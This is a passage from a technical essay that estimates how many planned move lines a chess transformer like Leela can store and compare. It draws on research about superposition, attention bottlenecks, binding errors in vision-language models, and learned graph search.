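The estimates depend on the number of possible moves. Leela Chess Zero's documentation gives its convolutional networks a move output of length 1,858. The transformer networks instead score every pair of starting and destination squares in a 64 × 64 table and add terms for promotions, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Most of the table's 4,096 entries are not possible chess moves. Counting the moves of a queen and a knight from every square gives 1,792, which includes the moves of all the other pieces. Pawns can promote along 22 pairs of starting and destination squares, and each pair needs three extra labels for the choice of piece, which adds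 66 and again gives 1,858.

In the table, the ceiling comes from the best-threshold formula, $d \approx 2k\ln m$, and the dependable number comes from the stricter formula, which keeps both false alarms and misses rare.

| Code | Active features per line | Possible features | Ceiling | Dependable | Does it bind the moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move and depth | 5 | 9,290 | 8 lines | 3 lines | No |
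| Move, depth and line tag | 5 | 9,290 for each tag | 6 lines | 3 lines | Yes |
| Pairs of consecutive moves | 4 | 13.8 million | 5 lines | 3 lines | Mostly |
| One direction per complete line | 1 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 10 lines | 6 lines | Yes |

Line tags take little extra room because the room needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible features. Each extra tag adds 9,290 possible features, but a line still has only five active ones. In the dependable column, the increase is too small to change the rounded figures.

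The pair code has features such as "rook to h4 as the third move, then king to g7 as the fourth". Consecutive pairs overlap by one move, so a later layer can follow a line from one pair to the next without any tag. This fails when two lines have the same move at the same depth. If A and B share their third move, the pairs don't determine whether A's opening leads to A's ending or B's. Candidate lines from the same position may well share moves in this way. Features for three consecutive moves would fix this case and still leave room for five lines at the ceiling, but the code would need 19 billion possible features.

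Giving each complete line its own direction takes the least room in the vector, because each line activates only one feature. But the network then needs a separate readout for each line. There are 1,858⁵ sequences of five move labels, or about 22 million billion. Most are illegal, but a network with 109 million parameters couldn't store readouts for even a tiny fraction of them.

A network could avoid storing the directions by computing each one from the line's five moves, for example with repeated convolution. A later layer could then check for a particular line with one inner product. Without a list of candidates, it would have to test every possible line to find which were present. Plate makes the same distinction for plain sums of vectors, which let a reader recognise an item but not recall it.

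Counting bits gives a similar answer. At half a bit per neuron, 768 neurons hold 384 bits, enough for seven lines of 54 bits, although many individual readings fail at that load. Storing six lines, the dependable number, requires 0.42 bits per neuron. Storing ten complete lines, the upper limit, would require 0.71, which is more than Frady and colleagues found such memories can hold except in extreme cases. An ordinary reading step therefore could not recover ten lines at this width.

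### The rest of the vector

All these estimates assume that the vector holds only plans. In practice, it also has to represent the square, the pieces that bear on it and whatever else the network has computed, and these other active features add to the same noise. The next table shows how many of them the line-tag code can tolerate if they are as strong as the planned moves.

| Lines stored | Other active features at the ceiling | Other active features if readings must be dependable |
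|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | none fit |
| 5 | 10 | none fit |
| 4 | 16 | none fit |
| 3 | 22 | 1 |
| 2 | 29 | 7 |
| 1 | 37 | 15 |

With eight other features active, the dependable number of lines is one, and with sixteen it is zero. Even at the ceiling, no line fits when 38 other features are active.

These numbers are small compared with the few hundred directions that can be active on one token in Claude 3 Sonnet, though many of those may be weak and add little noise. If the vector for a square typically has several dozen strong features, this code can't also hold complete lines of moves.

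The network can write its plans more strongly. At strength 3, the background counts for only a ninth as much relative to the planned moves. But each planned move then disturbs the rest of the vector as much as nine ordinary features would, so two five-move lines would add noise of about 0.34 to every reading of the board.

The network could also reserve some dimensions for planning, such as 256 of the 768. If it kept everything else out of them, the background would not interfere. In that space the line-tag code has a ceiling of two lines, and one that a reader could depend on.

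A vector's capacity grows roughly in proportion to its width. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a newer Leela network with a width of 1,024. If the vector holds nothing else, that width raises the maximum from six lines to nine, and the number it can hold dependably from three to four. A vector holding one dependable line could also hold 22 other features instead of 15.

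### Cheaper ways to hold a plan

A network can save room by storing moves that several lines share only once. If three five-move lines share their first two moves, they take 11 features instead of 15. Sharing also makes binding easier. Two five-move lines that differ only in their last move need six features, and depth tags alone are enough to prevent those features from being recombined into a false line.

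But shared openings help least when the network chooses its next move, because it has to compare lines with different first moves, and those have no opening in common. Shared openings help more with storing several replies to one candidate move.

A network can also save room by working out a line, judging it, and keeping only its first move and a value. Each candidate then needs one feature, whose strength can represent the value, so binding is no longer a problem. By the dependable formula, 768 dimensions could hold 19 such candidates out of 1,858 possible first moves. With that many candidates, the noise in each value would be around 0.16, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two moves with similar values.

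According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's policy output is trained to match how often a tree search visited each available move, and its value output is trained to predict the result of the game. Neither target includes any move after the first, so a network could discard a line's later moves as soon as it had used them to evaluate the first. Later layers could then no longer extend the line or detect a mistake in its third move.

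In some problems, a network can store a map of states instead of whole lines of moves. For example, a walker who has to go five blocks east and five blocks north on a street grid has 252 shortest routes, but they pass through only 36 corners. If the network stores each corner's distance from the goal and no routes, a later layer can still find a complete route by repeatedly stepping to a closer corner.

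This works because many routes pass through the same few places. But in chess, three five-move lines can lead through up to 15 different positions, and a position is much harder to specify than a move. A map of these positions would take more room than the lines it replaced, unless it recorded only selected facts, such as which squares are safe.

Using the rules of chess could also reduce the room a line takes. A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves. If a later layer could compute which moves were legal at each point in a line, it would have to distinguish between 35 candidates instead of 1,858. The formula from Frady and colleagues would then give 768 components room for 25 moves at a 1% error rate, or five lines instead of three. But the layer would need to represent the board as it would stand after the earlier moves, which takes room too.

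### Binding errors in vision-language models

Large trained networks make binding errors, at least with pictures. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on images with several simple objects. Newer models have replaced these four, so the error rates are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

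In one task, the models had to detect whether an image contained a certain object among 4 to 50 others. When the target had a colour of its own, such as one green circle among red ones, the models were always right, no matter how many other objects there were. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was around 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. Only the second version requires matching colours to shapes.

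In another task, the models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the sets of three objects in which one pair shared one feature and another pair shared a different one. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X, the visual counterpart of a recombined line. Errors increased with the number of these sets as well as with the number of objects.

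This suggests that the models had some form of binding between colours and shapes, which worked less well for similar objects. If they had simply stored separate lists of colours and shapes, three objects that differed in both would have been the worst case, because their features could form six false combinations, while the green and yellow example allows only one. Instead, the models did better when objects had fewer features in common. Their binding may be comparable to the pair code, which fails when two lines share a move. This explanation remains a guess, because Campbell and colleagues could not look inside these commercial models.

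Presenting the material in parts reduced the errors, though most of Gemini's remained. In a test of visual analogies with every pair of objects in one image, GPT-4v listed all the objects' features correctly in 85% of cases, and its accuracy on the analogies was 91%. When each pair had its own image, those figures rose to 100% and 99%. Gemini's accuracy on the analogies rose only from 56% to 60%. It could list all the features correctly even with every pair in one image, but when asked for a single feature of one particular object, it was right in only 81% of cases, and in 83% with separate images.

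The study makes the capacity claim about planning more plausible by showing that a network can recognise individual features reliably and still confuse their combinations as the load grows. The improvement with separate images also fits the idea that handling one line at a time avoids interference. But the objects in these pictures were arbitrary, whereas the moves in a chess line constrain one another, which gives a network more ways to reject false combinations. The study also doesn't show that any single vector was full. Models of this kind usually divide an image into many patches, each with its own vector, and the errors could arise when later layers combine information from those patches.

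## Does spreading plans over many positions remove the limit?

A single vector of width 768 can reliably hold about three tagged five-move lines if it holds nothing else. A layer of Leela has 64 of these vectors, one per square, so it could store up to 64 times as much. The table scales up the earlier estimates for the line-tag code, in which each planned move has a feature that records its depth and its line.

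| Other strong features on each square | Dependable lines per square | Dependable lines per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 3 | 192 |
| 2 to 7 | 2 | 128 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 | 64 |
| 16 or more | 0 | 0 |

These figures treat each square separately. If later layers need every reading in the layer to be right, there are 64 times as many chances of a mistake, and the figure in the first row drops to slightly under two lines per square, or about 120 in all.

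A network can also raise the zero in the last row by writing the same move on several squares. If the interference on those squares is unrelated, averaging four copies halves the noise. By the same formula, four copies of each move would leave room for about 70 lines with 16 other features on every square, and about 20 lines with 40 others. But the copies add noise for everything else, since 70 lines in four copies would add about 22 features to each vector.

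Storing the opening moves that several lines share only once saves more room. A tree with three choices at each of five moves has 243 lines, but the network would need to store only 363 moves, fewer than six per square. Even this tree would fit in one layer if the moves were spread evenly over the squares and the squares held little else. A shortage of storage therefore can't by itself explain why a network would hold only one line.

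In practice, plans are unlikely to be spread evenly over positions. Leela tends to store a move on the squares it involves, and a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban also stores its plan across the board. This helps because a square that records only the moves arriving on it has to distinguish about 29 moves at each depth instead of 1,858. But if every candidate line captures on the same square, that square has to hold them all. Continuous thoughts remove the advantage of having many positions, because they force a search through one vector at a time.

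### Bringing the lines together

To choose between lines on different squares, a network has to bring information about them together in one place. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. An attention *head* computes three vectors for each position, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. It compares one position's query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. A layer has several heads, which do this separately.

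Averaging can destroy the information needed to compare two lines. Suppose one square stores a worth of 0.6 for line A and another stores 0.5 for line B, both using the same feature. An attention head that attends equally to the two squares returns 0.55, which doesn't show which line is better. Two heads can avoid this by fetching the numbers separately and writing them along different directions. One head is enough if the squares already use different features for the worth of each line.

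Whatever attention brings to a square must then fit in that square's vector. The vector can hold about three complete lines, or 19 by the earlier estimate if it holds only each line's first move and a value. Different lines can also be compared at different squares in the same layer, so no single square has to hold them all. Attention therefore limits how much can be brought together at one square to far less than the layer can store, but still more than one line.

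*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) measures this bottleneck as the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision. Up to a constant, that is how many bits one attention layer can deliver to one position. If Leela's heads split the width, as heads usually do, a layer can deliver 768 numbers to a square. At 8 bits per number, that would be enough for 113 five-move lines, but this count ignores interference.

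Their main theorem describes a task where the bottleneck matters. The input lists a directed graph's edges, with each edge's source and target at separate positions, and ends with a query node that has exactly one outgoing edge. The network must return that edge's target. With a single layer, the product of heads, width and precision must grow in proportion to the number of edges, which can be of order $N^2$ for a graph with $N$ nodes.

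In a one-layer model, the weight a head gives to a target depends only on that target, its place in the list and the query, not on the source in the neighbouring position. The head therefore can't single out the target it needs, and its output must preserve information about all of them. With two layers, the first copies each edge's source to the position of its target, and the second picks out the target whose source matches the query. The construction then needs only order $N \log N$, and it carries out a complete depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backs up.

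The theorem suggests that it matters where a planning network combines a line's value with its tag. If the two are on different squares, a later square may have to collect all the values and tags to find the right value. If an earlier layer has already put them on the same square, one attention head can find the value directly. The theorem gives no figure for how many chess lines a trained network could compare, because it requires a correct answer on every graph and concerns width, not total parameters or running time.

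### More heads can do what more width cannot

Width and heads are not interchangeable. Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues prove this in *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (2026), using the *endpoint selection problem*. The input is an edge of a directed graph, written as two nodes in order, followed by a selector and a fixed query token. The network must return the first node if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2.

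With one layer, one head and no other processing, this is impossible on any graph that contains a cycle, no matter how wide or precise the network is. The shortest cycle has an edge from $a$ to $b$ and another from $b$ to $a$. In this model, the head's output is a sum of a part from the edge and a part from the selector, apart from a positive scaling factor that can't change which node wins. Let $p$ and $q$ be how strongly the orders $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ favour the answer $a$ over $b$, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the same for the two selectors. The correct answers require

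$$s_1 + p > 0,\quad s_2 + p < 0,\quad s_1 + q < 0,\quad s_2 + q > 0 .$$

The first and last conditions add up to $s_1+s_2+p+q>0$, while the middle two add up to $s_1+s_2+p+q<0$, so the four conditions can't all hold. Tesfaye and colleagues extend the argument to longer cycles by induction.

A model with two heads and a width of only five can solve the problem for any directed graph. One head gives more weight to the first node and the other to the second. The selector changes the share of weight that the matching head gives its node, which is enough to change the answer. When every pair of nodes has edges in both directions, the best possible one-head model is right 75% of the time. Tesfaye and colleagues found that trained one-head models reached only about 65 to 72%, even when they were much wider than the number of nodes, while two-head models reached 100%.

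The model in the proof has only one attention layer, and its query can't change with the selector. It also has no feedforward layers, which in a full transformer process each position's vector nonlinearly after attention. The result therefore doesn't show that a chess network has too few heads. But if researchers test for a limit on planning by widening a network without adding heads, and find that it holds no more lines, they may have missed a bottleneck in attention.

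### How many relations can one layer use?

Heads also have to find the right positions. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) asks how many relations one layer can store for this. There are $m$ items, each with a fixed vector of width $d$, and $m'$ directed relations between them. Given any selection of the items, the layer must identify every related pair from its queries and keys alone. The resource is the *total key dimension*, which is the number of heads times the width of each head's keys.

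A counting argument gives a lower limit. The query and key matrices contain $2d$ numbers for each unit of total key dimension. If each number has a fixed precision, the matrices can take only so many different settings, and there must be at least one setting for every possible set of $m'$ relations. The total key dimension therefore has to grow at least as fast as

$$\frac{m'}{d}\log\frac{m^2}{m'} .$$

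Adler also constructs layers that come close to this limit. When each item relates to exactly one other, these layers need order $(m/d)\log m$, or $(m/d)(\log m)^2$ with the usual softmax weights.

Several heads have an advantage over one because the items' overlapping vectors interfere more when a head has to cover more targets. In Adler's construction, a single head that covers all the targets needs a total key dimension of order $(m/d)^2\log m$, while $m/d$ heads that divide the targets need only order $(m/d)\log m$. For the 9,290 move-and-depth features in the chess example, $m/d$ is about 12. Adler does not rule out a better design with one head.

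In training runs on this idealised layer, where a relation counted if any one head scored it highly enough, the smallest total key dimension that worked was about 1.19 times $(m\log m)/d$. The best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to $m/d$. In a more realistic test, Adler used the word vectors of the smallest GPT-2, which has the same width as Leela. Each of 16 positions contained the sum of two word vectors. The layer had to find the position containing a learned partner of the query word, then return the other word at that position. With a total key dimension of 512, models with several heads came close to perfect accuracy, while one-head models either failed completely or levelled off at about 81%.

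This capacity limits the relations that a layer stores permanently in its weights, not the number of candidate plans it can hold active on one board. If the keys in a layer of Leela have 768 dimensions in total, Adler's fitted formula would allow tens of thousands of relations, though he only tested it with up to 4,096 items. That is far too few to store a separate relation for each of the 13.8 million possible pairs of consecutive moves. A network that joins moves into lines therefore needs a more general rule, such as matching the position where one part of a line ends with the position where another begins.

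### A network that searches from every position

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues found a rule of this kind in trained networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025). Each input lists the edges of a directed graph without cycles, in random order, and names a start and a goal. The network must return the next vertex on a path to the goal. In a simple case with two branches, it can't safely choose the first step until it has searched far enough to see which branch leads to the goal. Saparov and colleagues call the number of steps it must search the *lookahead*.

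The network's accuracy depended heavily on the training graphs. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually only a step or two away. A network trained on these was right 93% of the time at a lookahead of four, but only 26% at five. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced set in which all lookaheads were equally common and the answer couldn't be guessed from simple clues, such as how many edges a vertex has. A six-layer network with one attention head per layer was trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 vertices each. It was at least 96% accurate at every lookahead up to 20, the maximum that fit in the input.

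The researchers studied how the network did this by changing attention weights one at a time and recording which changes affected the answer. They then replaced vertices and positions in the input to see what information each important attention step depended on. They used these dependencies to reconstruct the computation for 2,000 inputs per network.

The networks search from all vertices at once. The position for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from that vertex. At each layer, attention finds a vertex at the edge of this set and adds that vertex's own set to it. For example, if the set for vertex 1 contains vertex 3, and the set for vertex 3 contains vertex 5, the next layer can add vertex 5 to the set for vertex 1. The reach of each set can double at every layer, so six layers could in theory cover paths of 64 steps. Some networks may instead work backwards, storing the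 vertices from which each vertex can be reached.

This *path-merging* algorithm accounted for 92 to 99% of the balanced examples, depending on the lookahead, in the network trained on all lookaheads, and at most 5% in an untrained network. The trained network didn't always merge the largest sets available, probably because it had more layers than it needed. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 was still 96% accurate at a lookahead of 14, but fell to 84% at 15 and about 50% at 20.

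These networks show that training doesn't always produce a search along one line. They expand many paths in parallel, and they save most of the space this would take by storing sets of places instead of complete routes. They also divide the search among positions. The last position only has to return the next step, because the others have already worked out which places lead to which. Chess suits this method less well, because lines of play share fewer board positions and the graph of future board positions isn't part of the input.

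### Why did larger graphs cause trouble?

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, with 236 million examples per run. The share that learned the task fell towards zero as they raised the maximum to around 50 vertices. They then fixed the maximum at 31 vertices and trained networks with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters. Larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but parameter count had no clear relationship with how much training a network needed to solve the task.

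Running out of space is an unlikely explanation. At a given size, some starting points led to a solution and others didn't, although the networks had the same capacity. The earlier six-layer network also learned graphs of up to 41 vertices when it received more training. The set of reachable vertices also takes little room in these networks. The paper gives a hidden dimension of 16, but the vectors must be wider, because each input vector includes a separate coordinate for every vertex and every position. One coordinate per vertex is enough to store any set of vertices without interference.

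Depth doesn't seem to be the problem either. If the number of steps a model can look ahead doubles at each layer, eight layers cover 256 steps, while a balanced graph with 50 vertices has a lookahead of at most 24. Ma and Sojoudi use a separate construction to prove that a transformer with $k$ layers, a fixed number of heads per layer and a width proportional to the number of vertices can check $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 33 steps for eight layers.

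Writing the search out in steps didn't solve the problem. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to predict one move of a depth-first search at a time, and others to pick a visited vertex and then name one of its unvisited neighbours. Both tasks need only a few layers, but the networks still did poorly on larger graphs, and making the networks bigger didn't help. In the second task, they could pick a vertex well but struggled to name a neighbour. Ma and Sojoudi's construction does this kind of lookup in two layers, so the difficulty is more likely in learning the task than in representing it.

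A capacity limit can still cause a learning failure indirectly. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies simplified transformers that predict which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. With non-negative weights, $L$ layers can handle every graph in which connected nodes are at most $3^L$ steps apart, but cannot handle greater distances. The simplified model gets wider at every layer, so this limit comes only from depth.

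If too many training graphs exceed the limit, a correct search can't produce the right answers for them, and the network instead learns a shortcut, guessing that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes was almost perfect on similar graphs, but failed on nearly every graph that consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, even though the ends of each chain are nine steps apart, which is within the limit. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that exceeded the limit from the training data, the same kind of network learned to handle the chains.

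This probably isn't what happened to Saparov and colleagues' networks, which had enough layers for their graphs and training data designed to defeat such shortcuts. But it shows that a network can learn to do less than it has the capacity for when it could never have solved a large share of its training examples. When that share was small, Ye and colleagues found that their simplified model still handled the chains perfectly. In a game, some positions will always need a deeper search than the network can do. If they are common enough in training, they could push the network towards rules of thumb even in positions it could search deeply enough.

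The scaling experiments made the networks wider, but the standard design had only one head per layer, so the effect of adding heads remains untested. The successful runs show that one head can be enough, at least for the graphs those networks learned. More heads might still make the algorithm easier to find. This is worth testing because some of Adler's one-head models failed completely and others learned part of the task.

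## Does comparing plans cost more than storing them?

A layer of Leela may have room for many lines, but a search must also find the legal moves at the end of each line, extend the line, judge the resulting position and compare the judgements. All of these steps compute new features from stored ones, which can take far more resources than storing features does.

### One search step as a list of conjunctions

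A graph search can extend line $j$ from state $s$ to state $t$ only if line $j$ has reached $s$ and an edge leads from $s$ to $t$. Each extension is therefore a *conjunction*, or logical AND, of two facts. If three lines each end in a position with 35 legal moves, a typical number in chess, then 105 such conjunctions are true.

The layer must be able to compute many more conjunctions than that, because different ones are true on different inputs. The largest graphs that Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network learned had 41 vertices. There are 1,640 possible edges among 41 vertices, and so 4,920 possible conjunctions for three lines. Chess has too many positions for each to have its own feature, so a network would have to work out whether a move is legal from facts about the board at the end of each line. For a rook to move from h1 to h4, the rook must be on h1, h2 and h3 must be empty,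 and h4 must not hold a piece of the same colour. Combining these four facts takes three pairwise ANDs, and the network must also check that the move doesn't expose the king. With 1,858 possible moves, three lines need 5,574 outputs of the form "move $a$ is legal at the end of line $j$" at every step.

$K$ lines have $1{,}858K$ possible outputs, of which about $35K$ are true. Three lines therefore have about 105 true outputs, too many for one vector, which can hold at most about 42 active features. The network would have to spread them over several squares or discard most of them before writing anything back.

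One neuron can compute one AND, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. If each AND needs its own neuron, the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of lines. *Computation in superposition*, in which a layer computes more new features than it has neurons, could reduce the number of neurons needed.

### Sharing neurons between conjunctions

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how the same neurons can help compute the ANDs of many pairs of features. Each neuron sums a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if at least two features in its subset are active. A later layer reads the AND of two features by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

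In a small example with hand-picked subsets, eight features sit at the corners of a cube, and each of 14 neurons reads four corners. Six neurons each read the corners of one face, six each read the corners of a rectangle that joins two opposite edges, and two each read the alternate corners that form a tetrahedron. Any two corners then share three neurons, and any three corners share exactly one. There are 28 pairs of features, so the 14 neurons have to compute 28 ANDs.

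Suppose features 1 and 2 are active. The three neurons that read both features output 1 and all the others output 0, so the average for the pair (1, 2) is 1. One of the three neurons that read features 1 and 3 also reads feature 2, so it outputs 1, and the average for the pair (1, 3) is ⅓ instead of 0. The table shows what happens as more features become active.

| Active features | Reading if both of the pair are active | If one is active | If neither is active |
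|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | ⅓ | 0 or ⅓ |
| 3 | 1⅓ | ⅔ | 0 or ⅓ |
| 4 | 1⅔ | 1 | ⅓ or ⅔ |

Two lines with one state and one move each already make four features active. With four active features, a pair with only one active member gives the same reading that a true pair gives when two features are active. For example, line A's state paired with a move from neither line would give a reading of 1.

With few active features, the false readings shrink as the layer grows. A similar arrangement of 26 features uses 130 neurons for 325 ANDs, and with two features active, no false reading exceeds ⅙. Adding the two inputs would need no extra neurons, but one active feature would then give half the signal of two, however wide the layer. Hänni and colleagues want readings as close to 0 and 1 as possible so that a network can reliably compute further conjunctions from them. They show that being able to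 separate the true cases from the false ones is not enough for that.

In the random version, any three features share far fewer neurons than any two, and the ratio shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons. For a fixed number of active features, on the order of $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$ neurons are enough to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features to within $\varepsilon$. If the inputs themselves overlap, the number needed rises to the order of $\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2$, times further powers of $\log m$.

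These formulas guarantee savings only for enormous networks. The 9,290 move-and-depth features in the chess example form 43 million pairs, while $(\ln m)^8$ is 49 million. Smaller designs such as the cube can also achieve savings, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them at Leela's size.

### How many outputs can a layer compute?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit that applies to any design. For the tasks they study, computing $m'$ features takes at least on the order of

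$$m' \log m' \ \text{parameters} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{m' \log m'} \ \text{neurons}.$$

A layer of $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Representing $m'$ features without computing them can take as few as $\log m'$ neurons, so the number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with $n$.

The proof counts the tasks that a network's parameters must distinguish. Four inputs form six pairs, and a network could be required to output their ANDs in any of 6! = 720 orders. Any two orders give different outputs on some input, so each order needs its own setting of the parameters, and distinguishing 720 settings takes at least 10 bits. In general, $m'$ outputs have $m'!$ possible orders, so specifying one takes about $m'\log m'$ bits. A network with a fixed number of $n \times n$ weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight can store on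 the order of $n^2$ bits, so it needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons.

The limit still holds if the network is allowed some errors. If it may be wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of the test inputs, no single setting of the parameters can compute two tasks within the allowed error when they differ on more than a fraction $2\delta$ of those inputs, so the argument only needs to count tasks that are at least this different. It also covers permutations, where the network only has to move each feature to a new place, and conjunctions of more than two inputs. It doesn't depend on the activation functions or connections.

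For the 5,574 legality outputs of three lines, the formulas give about 263 neurons and 69,000 bits, if the unstated constants are 1 and the logarithms are base 2. By comparison, Leela has 109 million parameters. A layer of 768 neurons could compute up to about 62,000 outputs, enough for 33 lines. So the bound easily allows several lines, but not all 43 million pairs of move features.

It is also uncertain how far the bound applies to chess. Shi and colleagues point out that it concerns a network design that must be able to perform every task in a family, and that a single specialised function can need less. The rules of chess are the same for every line, so they may take fewer bits to describe than an arbitrary list of ANDs. Similarly, Hänni and colleagues can compute so many ANDs with so few neurons because their network always computes all pairs, so its parameters don't have to specify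 which ones.

Adler and Shavit also construct error-free networks that come close to their lower bound, using on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. When each input affects only a few outputs, the construction sends it along a separate overlapping channel for each of those outputs. But it assumes that only a small, fixed number of inputs are active. Allowing $v$ active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about $v2^v\log m$. For three lines of five planned moves each, $v=15$ and $v2^v$ is nearly half a million, so this construction would be useless. A better design might avoid that increase, since the lower bound doesn't require it.

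### Do the gates need a wider vector?

These results concern the number of neurons and parameters. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask how wide the stored vector must be if every gate has its own readout neuron. They give each of $m$ features a random direction and make $k$ of the features active. For each pair of features, a neuron adds their two readings, and the AND counts as true if the sum exceeds a threshold. Without interference the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 1.5.

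The pairs most likely to exceed the threshold by mistake are those with one active feature, which are only ½ below it. There are about $km$ such pairs, and the noise in the sum of two readings has variance $2k/d$. If the pairs' noises were independent, the largest would be about $\sqrt{2\ln(km)}$ standard deviations, and keeping it below ½ would require $d \gtrsim 16k\ln(km)$. When $\ln k$ is negligible compared with $\ln m$, this bound is about $16k\ln m$.

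But the noise in different pairs isn't independent, because every pair that contains the same inactive feature uses the same reading of it. The largest error comes mainly from the worst of $m$ single readings, whose variance is only $k/d$, which halves the required width to $8k\ln m$. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to nearly 2 doubles the margin for false pairs, which divides both requirements by four.

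| Goal | Threshold | Width if $\ln k$ is negligible | Active features at $d=768$, $m=9{,}290$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors near zero | 1.5 | $16k\ln m$ | 4 |
| All ANDs right on almost every input | 1.5 | $8k\ln m$ | 5 |
| Average number of errors near zero | best | $4k\ln m$ | 6 |
| All ANDs right on almost every input | best | $2k\ln m$ | 7 |
| All input features recovered | best | $2k\ln m$ | 17 |

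The first two goals differ because one unusually large reading can cause errors in a huge number of gates at once. In an extreme simulation with $1{,}024^{64}$ possible features, Li and colleagues found no errors on any of 4,096 random inputs, although the average number of errors per input was about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$. A planner needs the right answer on most boards, so the second goal is usually the relevant one.

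To first order, reliable conjunction then costs no more width than recovering its inputs, since both need $2k\ln m$. This is only true when possible features vastly outnumber active ones. The last column uses the full formulas, which include $\ln k$, and there the gap is large. A single threshold has to separate the two weakest active readings from the strongest active reading plus the strongest false one. Three extreme readings of active features enter this comparison, whereas recovery involves only one, and the width becomes

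$$d \gtrsim 2k\left(3\sqrt{\ln k} + \sqrt{\ln m}\right)^2 .$$

A network can avoid the extra width by working in two steps. It first recovers each feature with its own neuron, which needs only the width for recovery, and then computes the ANDs from the clean values. The vector can then hold 17 active features instead of 7, but the network needs up to 9,290 more neurons and an extra layer. So most of the extra resources for checking and extending lines can be neurons and parameters, while the stored vector stays the same width.

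Noise in the stored values can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal lines. With 16 other features active at a width of 768, a network would rank a line worth 0.5 above one worth 0.6 about 31% of the time. A wider vector would reduce these errors. Stronger values would too, but they would add noise to the rest of the vector.

### Running several evaluations in one network

Evaluating a position takes more than one AND, and a search that evaluates $K$ lines at once has to run $K$ of these computations in the same network. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) argued that a large network could contain many small ones, called circuits, as long as only a few were active on any input. The number of circuits that fit would grow with the large network's number of parameters rather than its number of neurons. Their error calculation for several layers was wrong, and Linsefors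 and Bushnaq (2025) corrected it in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, using a modified construction.

The new construction copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network, and two circuit neurons from different circuits never share more than one of these. Averaging the copies recovers the original value approximately. If the large network has $n$ neurons per layer, each circuit has $c$, and $z$ circuits are active at once, the number of circuits that fit is, apart from logarithmic factors, about

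$$T \approx \frac{n^2}{z^2c^2} .$$

The main source of error first appears in the second layer. Active circuits leak into inactive circuits that share neurons with them. The inactive circuits' weights are still in the network, so in the next layer they pass this false signal back to the active circuits as noise. The typical error after $l$ layers is of order $\frac{c}{n}\sqrt{(l-1)zT}$. The construction limits the error to this size by keeping most neurons used only by inactive circuits at zero.

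*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests this with weights set by hand. The network has 1,000 neurons per layer and contains 557 circuits of four neurons each, whereas only 250 would fit if every circuit had its own neurons. An active circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at each of five steps. On average, the results were better than a constant guess for the first three rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. But the worst circuit beat a constant guess for only two rotations when one circuit was active, and for only one rotation when two were active. With three active, it failed on the first rotation.

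The errors also grew faster than the theory predicted. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on others. More error correction would probably help, and a network designed only for rotations could do better. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes a construction with no error when exactly one circuit is active, but it doesn't directly extend to more than one active circuit.

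Superposition saves neurons only when most circuits are idle, so it doesn't help with planning if each line has its own complete evaluator and all $K$ evaluators are active together. In that case $z = T = K$, and the formula for $T$ limits the network to about $(n/c)^{2/3}$ evaluators, while giving each evaluator its own neurons allows $n/c$. With 1,000 neurons and four neurons per circuit, the limits are about 40 evaluators with superposition and 250 without it.

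A more plausible evaluator would consist of many small circuits, such as one that detects pins and another that detects back-rank mates, with only a few relevant to any line. Judging three lines at once would activate three times as many circuits. The network could then hold only a third as many circuits if just its typical error mattered, or a ninth as many if every circuit had to work on every input. If each line also needed its own copies of the circuits, the number of different patterns the network could detect would fall to a ninth or a twenty-seventh. Comparing more lines at once would therefore leave the network with less knowledge for judging each one.

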